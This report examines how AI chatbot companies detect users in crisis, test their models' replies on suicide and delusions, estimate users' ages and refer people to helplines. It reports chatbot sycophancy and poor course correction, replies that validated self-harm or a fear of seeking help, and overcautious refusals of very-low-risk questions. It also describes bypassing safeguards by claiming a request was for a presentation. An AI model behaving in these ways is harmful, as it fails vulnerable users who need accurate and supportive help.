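Professional bodies have so far published more surveys and warnings than treatment advice. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) attributed people's use of chatbots for mental health partly to loneliness and a shortage of clinicians. In a survey the association published in June 2026, 15 percent of psychologists said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 36 percent reported some dependency. The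 association's guide for patients, also from June, advises them to verify what a chatbot tells them and to limit use so that it does not displace sleep, work or social contact (epocrates, *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health*, 2026).

The American Psychiatric Association said on 9 April 2026 that it was still developing guidance. Its *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reported that 80 percent of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI.

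In Britain, the Royal College of Psychiatrists' 11 February press release, *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026), warned that long waits could lead to a dangerous reliance on chatbots. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reported on 30 October that seven in ten of the 197 practitioners surveyed by the British Psychological Society were concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. Neither the press release nor the survey is treatment guidance. On 26 March, three Irish professional bodies called for a ban on AI "therapy", according to IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026).

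There appears to be no trial of any treatment for patients whose crisis involved a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, but those trials tested chatbots as a treatment for depression and anxiety. The benefits were small and had faded three months later. Clinicians therefore have to use measures from ordinary care, some of which have much better evidence than others.

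| Measure | Evidence from ordinary care | Evidence from chatbot-related cases |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics for psychosis or mania | Many trials show a benefit | Individual patients |
| Long-acting injections | Fewer relapses in many studies, but mixed results in trials against tablets | One patient, who also cut down on the chatbot |
| Treating insomnia | Trials show better sleep, with small or uncertain effects on delusions | Individual patients who also had other treatment |
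| Family programmes | Trials show fewer relapses in schizophrenia | Relatives helped in individual cases |
| Stopping or limiting chatbot use | Borrowed from the treatment of behavioural addictions | Individual patients who also had other treatment |

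## How companies detect signs of crisis in a conversation

A chatbot company has the conversation on its servers as it happens, whereas a clinician usually meets a patient after a crisis has begun. Staff could not read every message from a billion users, so companies use risk detection software to look for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or danger to others.

### From a message to a different reply

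Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them. A classifier, usually a small AI model trained on labelled examples, processes the message along with some of the earlier conversation, because the user might only be talking about leaving a football team. It gives the text a score from 0 to 1, and the message raises an alert if the score is above a threshold the company has chosen. A score of 0.8 would raise an alert if the threshold were 0.7, but not if it were 0.9.

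On Claude.ai, an alert brings up a banner that directs the user to helplines, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. Under a plan in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), ChatGPT can instead send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The first stage is fast and errs on the side of flagging too much. A slower language model then checks what was flagged. If the model confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

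Companies also train the chatbot itself to detect distress, so its reply can change even when no alert appears. The reply and the alert sometimes conflict. Ash's classifier does not process the chatbot's replies, so a banner may appear beside a calm answer to someone who mentions having felt suicidal years ago.

### Delusions, fiction and jokes

A single message often reveals a risk of suicide but rarely reveals a delusion, because it seldom shows whether a claim is false or how firmly the user believes it. If a delusion grows over weeks, each message may look ordinary. For example, a man might ask about repeating numbers one week, cosmology the next, and how to resign from his job two weeks after that.

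OpenAI has tried to connect warning signs across separate chats. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in a later conversation. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would probably not help a user who believes he is a prophet but has not mentioned hurting anyone.

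Fiction, research questions and jokes cause false alerts because they contain the same words that people in crisis use. A student might complain, for example, that her thesis is killing her. Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. This is reasonable when the only result is a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but it would be a bad policy if an alert sent police to the novelist's home.

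Exempting fiction and research would reduce false alerts but would also give users an easy way around the safeguards. In one test, Stamatis and colleagues followed a harmful request with the claim that the answer was for a presentation. Some people in crisis may also find it easier to write about a suicidal character than about themselves.

### How often an alert is right

Three numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk. AI engineers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

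When few users are at risk, most alerts can be false, as in the earlier example about psychosis and mania. Suppose that 0.15 percent of 1.2 billion weekly users are at risk of suicide, in line with OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that a hypothetical detector has 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity.

People at risk: 1,200,000,000 × 0.15% = 1,800,000

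True alerts: 1,800,000 × 95% = 1,710,000

False alerts: 1,198,200,000 × 1% = 11,982,000

Positive predictive value: 1,710,000 ÷ 13,692,000 ≈ 12.5%

Only about one alert in eight correctly identifies a user at risk. For every user at risk there are more than 600 who are not, so even a 1 percent error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

The company could raise the threshold, but then it would miss more people. It could also add a second check, as Ash does. The last row of the table shows the result if the second check keeps 95 percent of the true alerts and removes 95 percent of the false ones.

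| Detector (invented error rates) | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alerts | People at risk missed | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95% | 99% | 12.0 million | 90,000 | 12% |
| Stricter threshold | 80% | 99.9% | 1.2 million | 360,000 | 55% |
| Very strict threshold | 60% | 99.99% | 0.1 million | 720,000 | 90% |
| Original threshold plus a second check | 90% | 99.95% | 0.6 million | 176,000 | 73% |

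Compared with the original threshold, the stricter one avoids almost 11 million false alerts but misses another 270,000 people at risk. The original threshold seems better for a helpline banner, because an unnecessary banner does little harm. The second check's trade-off is probably less favorable than it looks, because a short story realistic enough to trigger a false alert at the first stage might well trigger one at the second.

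A detector's error rate per message can be much lower than its error rate per person. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alert.

### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

Detecting a crisis helps little if the chatbot then replies badly. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI prepare its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the new model with older ones. They judged that it gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The reduction was 52 percent for suicide and self-harm,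 and 42 percent for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI does not give the rates behind these reductions. A 39 percent fall could mean that undesirable replies went from 50 percent to about 30, or from 10 percent to about 6.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 percent of cases. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. It limits the precision of any score, because a different panel might have marked many of the replies differently.

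OpenAI also had language models grade replies against its own policies. By this measure, the share of acceptable replies to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27.3 percent for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6 percent for the October version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For users who expressed an intention to harm themselves, it rose only from 87.4 to 93.3 percent. The August model scored low on delusions partly because the test concentrates on cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. But when OpenAI released that model, it had tests for self-harm and none for delusions, psychosis or mania.

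Automated grading may also be too generous. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rated possible responses to suicidal people as more appropriate than suicide experts did. The study used older models, and newer ones may be stricter.

### Single messages and whole conversations

A chatbot that responds safely to almost all messages tested one at a time can still fail in many longer conversations. In results Anthropic published in September 2026, 99.3 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's replies to potentially risky single messages about suicide or self-harm were harmless. In a second test, another Claude model played a user over several turns, and Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60 percent of conversations. This rose to 94 percent on Claude.ai because Anthropic adds a system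 prompt there, which gives the model instructions before every conversation.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% | Not available there |

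The margins of error for whole conversations without a system prompt are 9 to 14 percentage points, too wide to rank the models reliably. The gap between scores on single messages and on whole conversations is much larger. Part of it arises because one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. But if a model got 99.3 percent of replies right, about 87 percent of 20-reply conversations would still have no bad reply. The rest of the gap probably comes from harder scenarios, stricter grading, and replies that get worse as a conversation goes on.

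Another company that builds a companion chatbot on Claude without similar instructions in the system prompt may get results closer to those in the middle column, although Anthropic encourages developers to add their own safeguards.

Newer models are not always better. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed them. The older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent on whole conversations without a system prompt, but Anthropic has since revised its tests, so that score is not directly comparable with those in the table.

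Anthropic has also tested whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. It had newer models continue real conversations in which users of older Claude models had expressed mental health struggles or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. In a similar test of sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 percent of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37 percent of the time, but Anthropic found that its pushback could feel excessive. Anthropic had not selected the sycophancy conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Even so, Opus 4.5's result is a poor sign for users with delusions.

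OpenAI's scores also depend heavily on the test. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations where a risk of suicide or self-harm became clear only gradually. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, the earlier version must have responded safely at most two-thirds of the time on this newer test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made further significant gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. It was also less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests.

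### Independent tests

In the best-known independent test, now mainly of historical interest, McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2025, 100 times each. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, a follow-up, put the same questions to five chatbots in March 2026. It reports that three psychiatrists and ten psychologists had sorted the questions into five levels of risk for the 2025 test.

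HealthDay reported that ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions directly, and that none of the three chatbots directly answered very-high-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the intermediate levels of risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, found a similar pattern across four studies. In one, GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran described to it, regardless of how acute the risk was.

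Stamatis and colleagues repeated the RAND questions with newer models through the developer interface. GPT-5 directly answered 34 percent of high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 79 percent and GPT-5.2 56 percent. All three almost never directly answered very-high-risk questions, except that GPT-5.1 directly answered one of them 81 percent of the time. Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, but four of the study's six researchers work for the company that makes it.

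Ash also gave direct answers to only 5 percent of the very-low-risk questions, which GPT-5 and its two successors always answered. Counting direct answers is a flawed way to measure safety, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all gets an excellent score. One of the medium-risk questions comes from a person who has suicidal thoughts and wants advice, and a refusal could leave that person feeling more alone.

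A good reply to someone in crisis asks about the danger, takes their distress seriously and makes it easier to reach someone who can help. Anthropic's reviewers checked for these qualities in Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. It asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 did, and it did not promise that crisis lines never contact emergency services. But it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or validated a user's fear of seeking help. A test for dangerous instructions alone would have passed these replies, because they discouraged self-harm and recommended human support.

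Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found similarly mixed results for Claude. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and held firm even if they pushed back or changed the subject. However, the organisation also found that Claude often misjudged whether to give information, listen, or refer the user to outside help.

### What outsiders cannot check

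Outsiders can send a chatbot test messages, but they cannot see the score a message received, how close it came to the threshold, or how often OpenAI's classifiers are wrong. OpenAI relies on those classifiers to estimate how many users are in distress, and Diel and colleagues point out that nobody has independently verified the estimates. Companies also write most of their own test conversations and decide what counts as a pass. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, says the industry still has no agreed way to identify suicidal thoughts or define an appropriate response.

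Shared tests would make models easier to compare. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from one such test, VERA-MH, with clinicians' judgements of the same simulated conversations. VERA-MH is open-source, so anyone can run it, but it cannot measure how often a company's detector misses real users in crisis.

In Slingshot AI's study of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to search 20,000 real conversations, from users who had agreed to share them, for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that this model had flagged but Ash's classifier had not. They found no suicidal user who had not received crisis resources, but three mentions of self-harm had not triggered any. No psychologist read conversations that both the classifier and the language model had missed, so the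 researchers describe their failure rate of 0.38 percent among flagged conversations as a lower bound.

To find the cases that every automated system misses, an auditor would have to read conversations that none of them flagged. In the worked example with the original threshold, the auditor would have to review about 13,000 unflagged users to find one whom the detector had missed. Even then, the auditor could recognise only people who had written something about their suicidal thoughts.

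## How companies determine whether a user is a child

Whether a reply is suitable can depend on the user's age, but a chatbot company cannot see who is typing. It can ask for a birth date, predict the user's age from behaviour, estimate it from a picture of the face, or check an identity document. The methods that are harder to get around generally collect more sensitive data, so companies tend to start with the birth date and ask for a picture or a document only when they doubt that date.

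### A declared birth date

Most chatbot services ask new users for a date of birth or ask them to confirm that they are old enough. This intrudes very little on the user's privacy. ChatGPT automatically adds protections for anyone who gives an age under 18 at sign-up, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

Asking for a date of birth identifies only the teenagers who tell the truth. A 13-year-old can enter a false birth year, as Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools, warns in its guide to Character.AI. The company cannot count the users who lie successfully, so it does not know the method's error rate.

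In some US states, app stores now have to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers. Anthropic uses this information to keep people under 18 out of Claude's mobile app, though a teenager using a parent's phone would probably still get in.

### Age prediction from behaviour

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a machine-learning model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include the general topics the user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The model could mistake an adult for a teenager, such as a tutor who uses ChatGPT for algebra homework outside school hours.

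OpenAI's age prediction can override the birth date a user gave. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer, under-18 version when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. An adult can then restore full access with a selfie or an identity document.

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* provides the best available figure, citing *The Wall Street Journal*: the system at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, it would misclassify about 12 million children and teenagers. OpenAI may have improved the system since that report in March 2026.

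The error rate among minors who lie about their age could be much higher than 12 percent. If that figure covers all minors, and 70 percent of them gave their true birth date and were all treated correctly, ChatGPT would have missed 40 percent of the rest (12 ÷ 30).

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, independently tested whether ChatGPT would detect young teenagers using accounts with false birth dates. Testers registered as adults, then posed as young teenagers and sent about 1,000 prompts over a week on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot's replies acknowledged it (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

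This is a serious failure, because the system has little left to predict when a user says she is 13. It also suggests that OpenAI does not treat a new account with an adult birth date as an uncertain case. However, the test does not measure how many real teenagers the system would identify. A week may be too short for a model that relies partly on long-term patterns, and the adult testers may have used ChatGPT at hours more typical of adults than of teenagers.

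The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teen version and considered the process for getting out of it an invasion of their privacy. Their complaints do not show how common the error is.

Other companies use similar models. Character.AI's model relies partly on which characters a user chooses to chat with, according to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Blake (2026) reports in *Google Starts Using AI in Canada to Flag Under-18 Accounts* that Google estimates whether its account holders are under 18 and extended the system to Canada in September 2026. In November, Meta expanded its age-estimation system for Instagram worldwide.

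Teenagers can try to evade age prediction by not mentioning school or by using an adult's account. Age prediction also reduces users' privacy, because the company analyses their habits and conversations. ChatGPT users who object can verify their age instead, if OpenAI offers them that option, but they must then give a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

### A face estimate

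For a face estimate, the user takes a live selfie and software guesses an age from it. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for this. Anthropic uses Yoti for users it suspects are under 18, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page gives an error rate. When the US standards agency NIST tested such software on visa photographs in 2024, the best program was off by about three years on average.

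An age estimate that is off by three years makes no difference for a 45-year-old, but it could classify a 16-year-old as 19. A provider can require a higher estimated age, such as 21, but then more young adults fail and have to show a document.

Requiring a live selfie makes it harder to pass an age check with a photograph of someone else, but a 14-year-old can still ask an older brother to take the selfie.

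A face is more sensitive than a birth date because nobody can change their face after a leak. Anthropic says that Yoti deletes a user's selfie as soon as it has checked their age, and reports only whether they passed. Persona deletes ChatGPT users' selfies within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age.

### An identity document

A passport or driving licence gives the user's date of birth, so checking one should be the most accurate method if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. Persona compares the photograph on the document with a selfie, which makes a borrowed licence harder to use. A younger sister who closely resembles the licence holder might still pass, and a parent can verify an account and then hand it to a child. OpenAI and Anthropic do not give error rates for document checks on their help pages.

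Some adults fail identity checks because they have no valid document or take a blurred picture. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that retaking the photograph in better light or trying another document fixes most failures. Google's *Update your account to meet age requirements* says that the company also accepts a credit card. A child can borrow a credit card or an identity document.

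Checking identity documents intrudes the most on privacy because a document shows the user's name, so a leak could connect a named person to an account full of messages about suicide. OpenAI says that it never receives the document. Anthropic's identity checks are separate from its age checks with Yoti. Persona holds the document and selfie from the identity checks, but Anthropic can look at the records when it reviews an appeal. The company told TechCrunch that its new document requirement affects only a small subset of users with flagged accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Biometric Update notes that the policy also covers templates of facial geometry, which some jurisdictions may treat as biometric data.

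### What changes for a minor

| Service | How the company identifies minors | What happens to their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Declared age and behaviour | OpenAI turns on ChatGPT for Teens |
| Claude | Users who say they are under 18, other signs of a minor, and app-store data in some US states | Anthropic disables the account or blocks sign-in |
| Character.AI | Choice of characters and other data, with face and document checks as a fallback | No open-ended chat |
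| Google | Declared age and machine-learning estimate | Extra protections on the account, and filtered replies in Gemini |
| Instagram | Declared age and machine-learning estimate | Meta applies Teen Account limits |

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which is a set of filters, instructions and features for users aged 13 to 17 rather than a separate model. ChatGPT is supposed to reduce teenagers' exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It may also remind them to take a break. A parent who links an account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and may receive an alert in an emergency, but cannot read the conversations.

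Fowler reports mixed results from tests before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused sexual role play, and it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But when a prompt called for a crisis resource, it named a hotline in only 23 percent of replies, down from 33 percent. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent. The testers used the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, so the comparison is fairly good, although OpenAI could have made other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks.

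Parents can see the topics their children discuss in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Meta's Teen Accounts on Instagram limit who can message teenagers and filter the content teenagers see. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings (EconoTimes, *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide*, 2026). Gemini had no alerts for parents in early November 2026, but Google appeared to be building them (Schenck, *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, 2026).

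Character.AI went further after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit as the deadline approached, according to Fortune (2025). It planned to let them keep making videos, stories and streams with the characters. To determine users' ages, it would start with its own age model and outside services, then use face or document checks where those proved insufficient, according to TechBriefly (2025). Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but it raised questions about how well the age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

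### The two kinds of error

If ChatGPT treats a 35-year-old novelist as a child, she may be unable to use it to write a violent scene until she proves her age. Even a small error rate would inconvenience many people. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, and that it recognises 88 percent of the minors and wrongly classes 5 percent of the adults as minors. The 5 percent is invented because OpenAI does not publish the real figure.

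Minors in the teen version: 100,000,000 × 88% = 88,000,000

Adults in the teen version: 1,100,000,000 × 5% = 55,000,000

Share of the teen version's users who are adults: 55 ÷ 143 ≈ 38%

If OpenAI set the model to classify more users as minors, the model would catch more of the 12 million minors it misses but restrict even more adults.

A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult can get romantic role play at two in the morning, and no parent will receive an alert. This error is also harder to notice than treating an adult as a child, because the teenager has no reason to complain, while the adult probably will. A company that judged its system by complaints would hear mostly about restricted adults and might loosen it too much.

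OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the teen version is reasonable, since an adult misclassified as a teen keeps the account and can usually correct the mistake in minutes. Anthropic's errors harm adults more, because the company disables the account until the user passes a check. A depressed adult who confides in Claude could suddenly lose access to it.

### Whether to exclude minors

Anthropic bars minors because it considers younger users more likely to be harmed by conversations with chatbots. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who advises the Youth AI Safety Institute, told Fowler that teenagers are especially sensitive to chatbots that seem to have feelings, because feeling understood and belonging are so rewarding at that age. The institute wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work, largely because many of them failed in the institute's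 own tests.

One objection to excluding teenagers is that it may send them somewhere worse. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites a survey in which 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. Many of them would keep using chatbots if one company closed their accounts. Some would move to a service with no teen version, and others would lie about their age to get the adult version of the same chatbot. Lying is a particular problem if age prediction misses most of those who do it.

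Exclusion may also remove a source of support. A 15-year-old who is waiting months for treatment, or is afraid to tell her parents about being bullied, may have nobody else to ask at night. This argument is weaker if the chatbot often fails to name a hotline or takes the place of someone who could help. Both objections rely more on reasoning than on data about what teenagers do after a ban.

Excluding minors seems more justified for companion chatbots, which encourage the attachment that worries Radesky, than for general assistants, which many teenagers need for schoolwork. For an assistant, an effective teen version would probably protect more children than a ban that many of them can evade.

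Most of the patients in the published reports of psychosis were adults, so even a perfect age check would not have protected them. The 13-year-old girl in London is an exception. ChatGPT's teen protections end when a user turns 18, which is about when the usual age range for a first episode of psychosis begins. Some of these protections, such as reminders to take a break and the rule that the chatbot should not claim to be conscious, could be just as useful to a 25-year-old.

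## How a chatbot passes a user in crisis to human help

When a company's software flags a user as possibly suicidal, the company has to decide how far to intervene. The mildest response is a more careful reply, and one of the strongest is a message to the user's mother. Most responses leave it to the user to contact someone. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compared the large AI companies' policies in February 2026. They knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a person or reported them to the police, although OpenAI may report threats against other people.

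### A supportive reply

A chatbot can respond to distress privately and within seconds. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, in which four mental health professionals decided that a good reply should, among other things, name a specific service and invite the person to keep talking. Few of the six chatbots in the study consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues then found that an open-source model, OLMo 2, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of risk. This pattern is worrying, though newer models may do better.

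Some crisis services use a method called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which people with no medical training can learn. They ask the person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. Someone Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots could do the same. The role suits chatbots fairly well because people already confide in them, but if a chatbot misses the danger, no human is there to correct it.

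### A crisis-line number

If the chatbot or a separate classifier detects a risk of suicide, the user usually sees how to reach a crisis line, a free service whose trained counsellors or volunteers talk to people in distress. In the United States, anyone can reach one by calling or texting 988. OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI all work with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries.

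The table draws on OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* and, for Google, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). Its information on Character.AI comes from a spokesperson's statement to Crisis Now, a site about crisis services, and from the site's own test.

| Chatbot | What a user in crisis sees | Partners |
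|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Local helplines, which the user can contact through one-click messages | ThroughLine |
| Claude | A banner with local helplines and a tool for writing a safety plan; it does not reappear for about two hours | ThroughLine for helplines, the non-profit Koko for the safety plan |
| Gemini | A one-touch panel to call, text or chat with a crisis line; the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation | Google is giving helplines $30 million over three years |
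| Character.AI | Mental health resources, which took the tester several clicks to reach | ThroughLine and Koko |

Chatbots give a user in crisis a helpline number almost at once, but it may be for the wrong country. In a test by The Verge, Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek pointed a user outside the United States to American crisis lines, though some also offered a few international numbers or asked where the user was. Anthropic says it now selects helplines by the user's location.

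A chatbot may fail to show the hotline number. When Futurism tested Character.AI in 2024, the hotline pop-up appeared in only three of 16 conversations, and only after two very explicit phrases. It seemed to appear more often after Futurism sent the company its questions.

### A direct connection to a counsellor

A button that opens a call or text saves a distressed person from copying down a number. Gemini has one, and Common Sense Media found that Claude also let testers call or text 988 from the platform. The user still has to press the button and may then have to wait for a counsellor. If there is a wait, Anthropic advises staying on the line, trying a text or web chat, or contacting another helpline.

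Anthropic does not send helplines the user's messages or account details, so the counsellor who answers knows nothing about the conversation. This protects the user's privacy, but someone who has just spent two hours explaining to a chatbot why they want to die has to explain it again to a stranger.

Clinicians try to avoid this with a "warm handoff", in which one professional personally connects the patient to the next. For example, a school nurse might walk a student to the counsellor and introduce her. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That research concerned mental health services in the same clinic, which are much easier to reach than a helpline.

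A chatbot could ask the user for permission to send the counsellor a short summary. Helplines would need enough staff for the extra callers, and a wrong summary could mislead the counsellor. Participants in a March 2026 workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with experience of suicide or self-harm considered the warm handoff a largely unsolved problem.

### Whether users follow a chatbot's referral

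There is little evidence on what people do after a chatbot gives them a crisis number. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) reports a survey of people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. One was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Sixteen percent of respondents said they went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers count this outcome as a modest success because the person did not act on the urge to hurt themselves. But the survey could only reach people who survived the crisis, and some of them might have gone to sleep without using a chatbot.

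Other online services have had trouble getting people to call. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, according to Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. Seventy percent score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10 percent of all test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline, so at least six in seven high scorers do not open it. These people had already found a helpline's website, so people chatting to an AI may be even less willing to call.

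A more persuasive referral might help. The Dutch researchers drew on an earlier trial in Koko's app to design a short intervention to reduce people's reasons for not calling. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports on a phone-based version. Participants engaged with the tool and rated its usability 76.7 out of 100, but few used any crisis service during the study, and ease of use doesn't solve that problem if people don't want to talk to a counsellor.

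AI companies could publish how often users open a helpline link, although a click does not show that the user spoke to a counsellor. The California Department of Public Health plans to review companies' data on crisis referrals under a new state law, and the review may provide the first public figures.

### Whether crisis lines help the people who call

The evidence is better for people who do call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines in countries including the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine reported that suicidal distress fell after the call.

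The studies measured distress in different ways, and several compared callers before and after the conversation. People tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later without help. To measure the line's effect, researchers would need a comparison group of similar people who did not get through, and they could not ethically turn suicidal callers away to create one. Reduced distress after a call also does not prove that the line prevents suicides.

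Still, the results all suggest that calling helps, and doing so places little burden on the person, which is enough reason to offer the number. The results do not show that a chatbot's banner works, because the benefit depends on how many people call after seeing it. People who call only because a chatbot kept suggesting it may also respond differently from those who chose to call.

### When the user ignores the number

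Some users close the banner showing a crisis line number and keep typing. They may stop listening or stop mentioning suicide if the chatbot repeats the number after every message, but they may end up confiding only in the chatbot if it never mentions the number again. Anthropic's two-hour gap between banners reduces the repetition, but a user's condition can change a lot in that time. Gemini's permanent option seems better because a user who changes their mind can find it without another interruption. The chatbot can also bring up the crisis line again if the danger increases.

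Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists some users' preference for the AI over a human as an unsolved challenge. Their reluctance can be reasonable, because crisis lines sometimes send police or an ambulance without the caller's consent, a practice counsellors call "active rescue". Saltz and Leibowicz heard that this can be especially dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital. Others have had bad experiences with hospitals or don't know that helplines exist.

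A good chatbot would ask what is putting the user off contacting a helpline. If the user fears the police, it could explain that conversations are generally confidential, with an exception for immediate, serious danger, and that the user can ask about the helpline's policy. It should not promise complete secrecy. Someone who cannot bear to speak aloud could text instead, or ask a friend to sit with them.

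The user could also write a safety plan. Koko's tool for writing one takes about five minutes, requires no account, and includes ways to cope and to make the user's surroundings safer. But Anthropic says that a plan is best made when the person feels steadier, and that it does not replace crisis support.

### Ending or limiting the conversation

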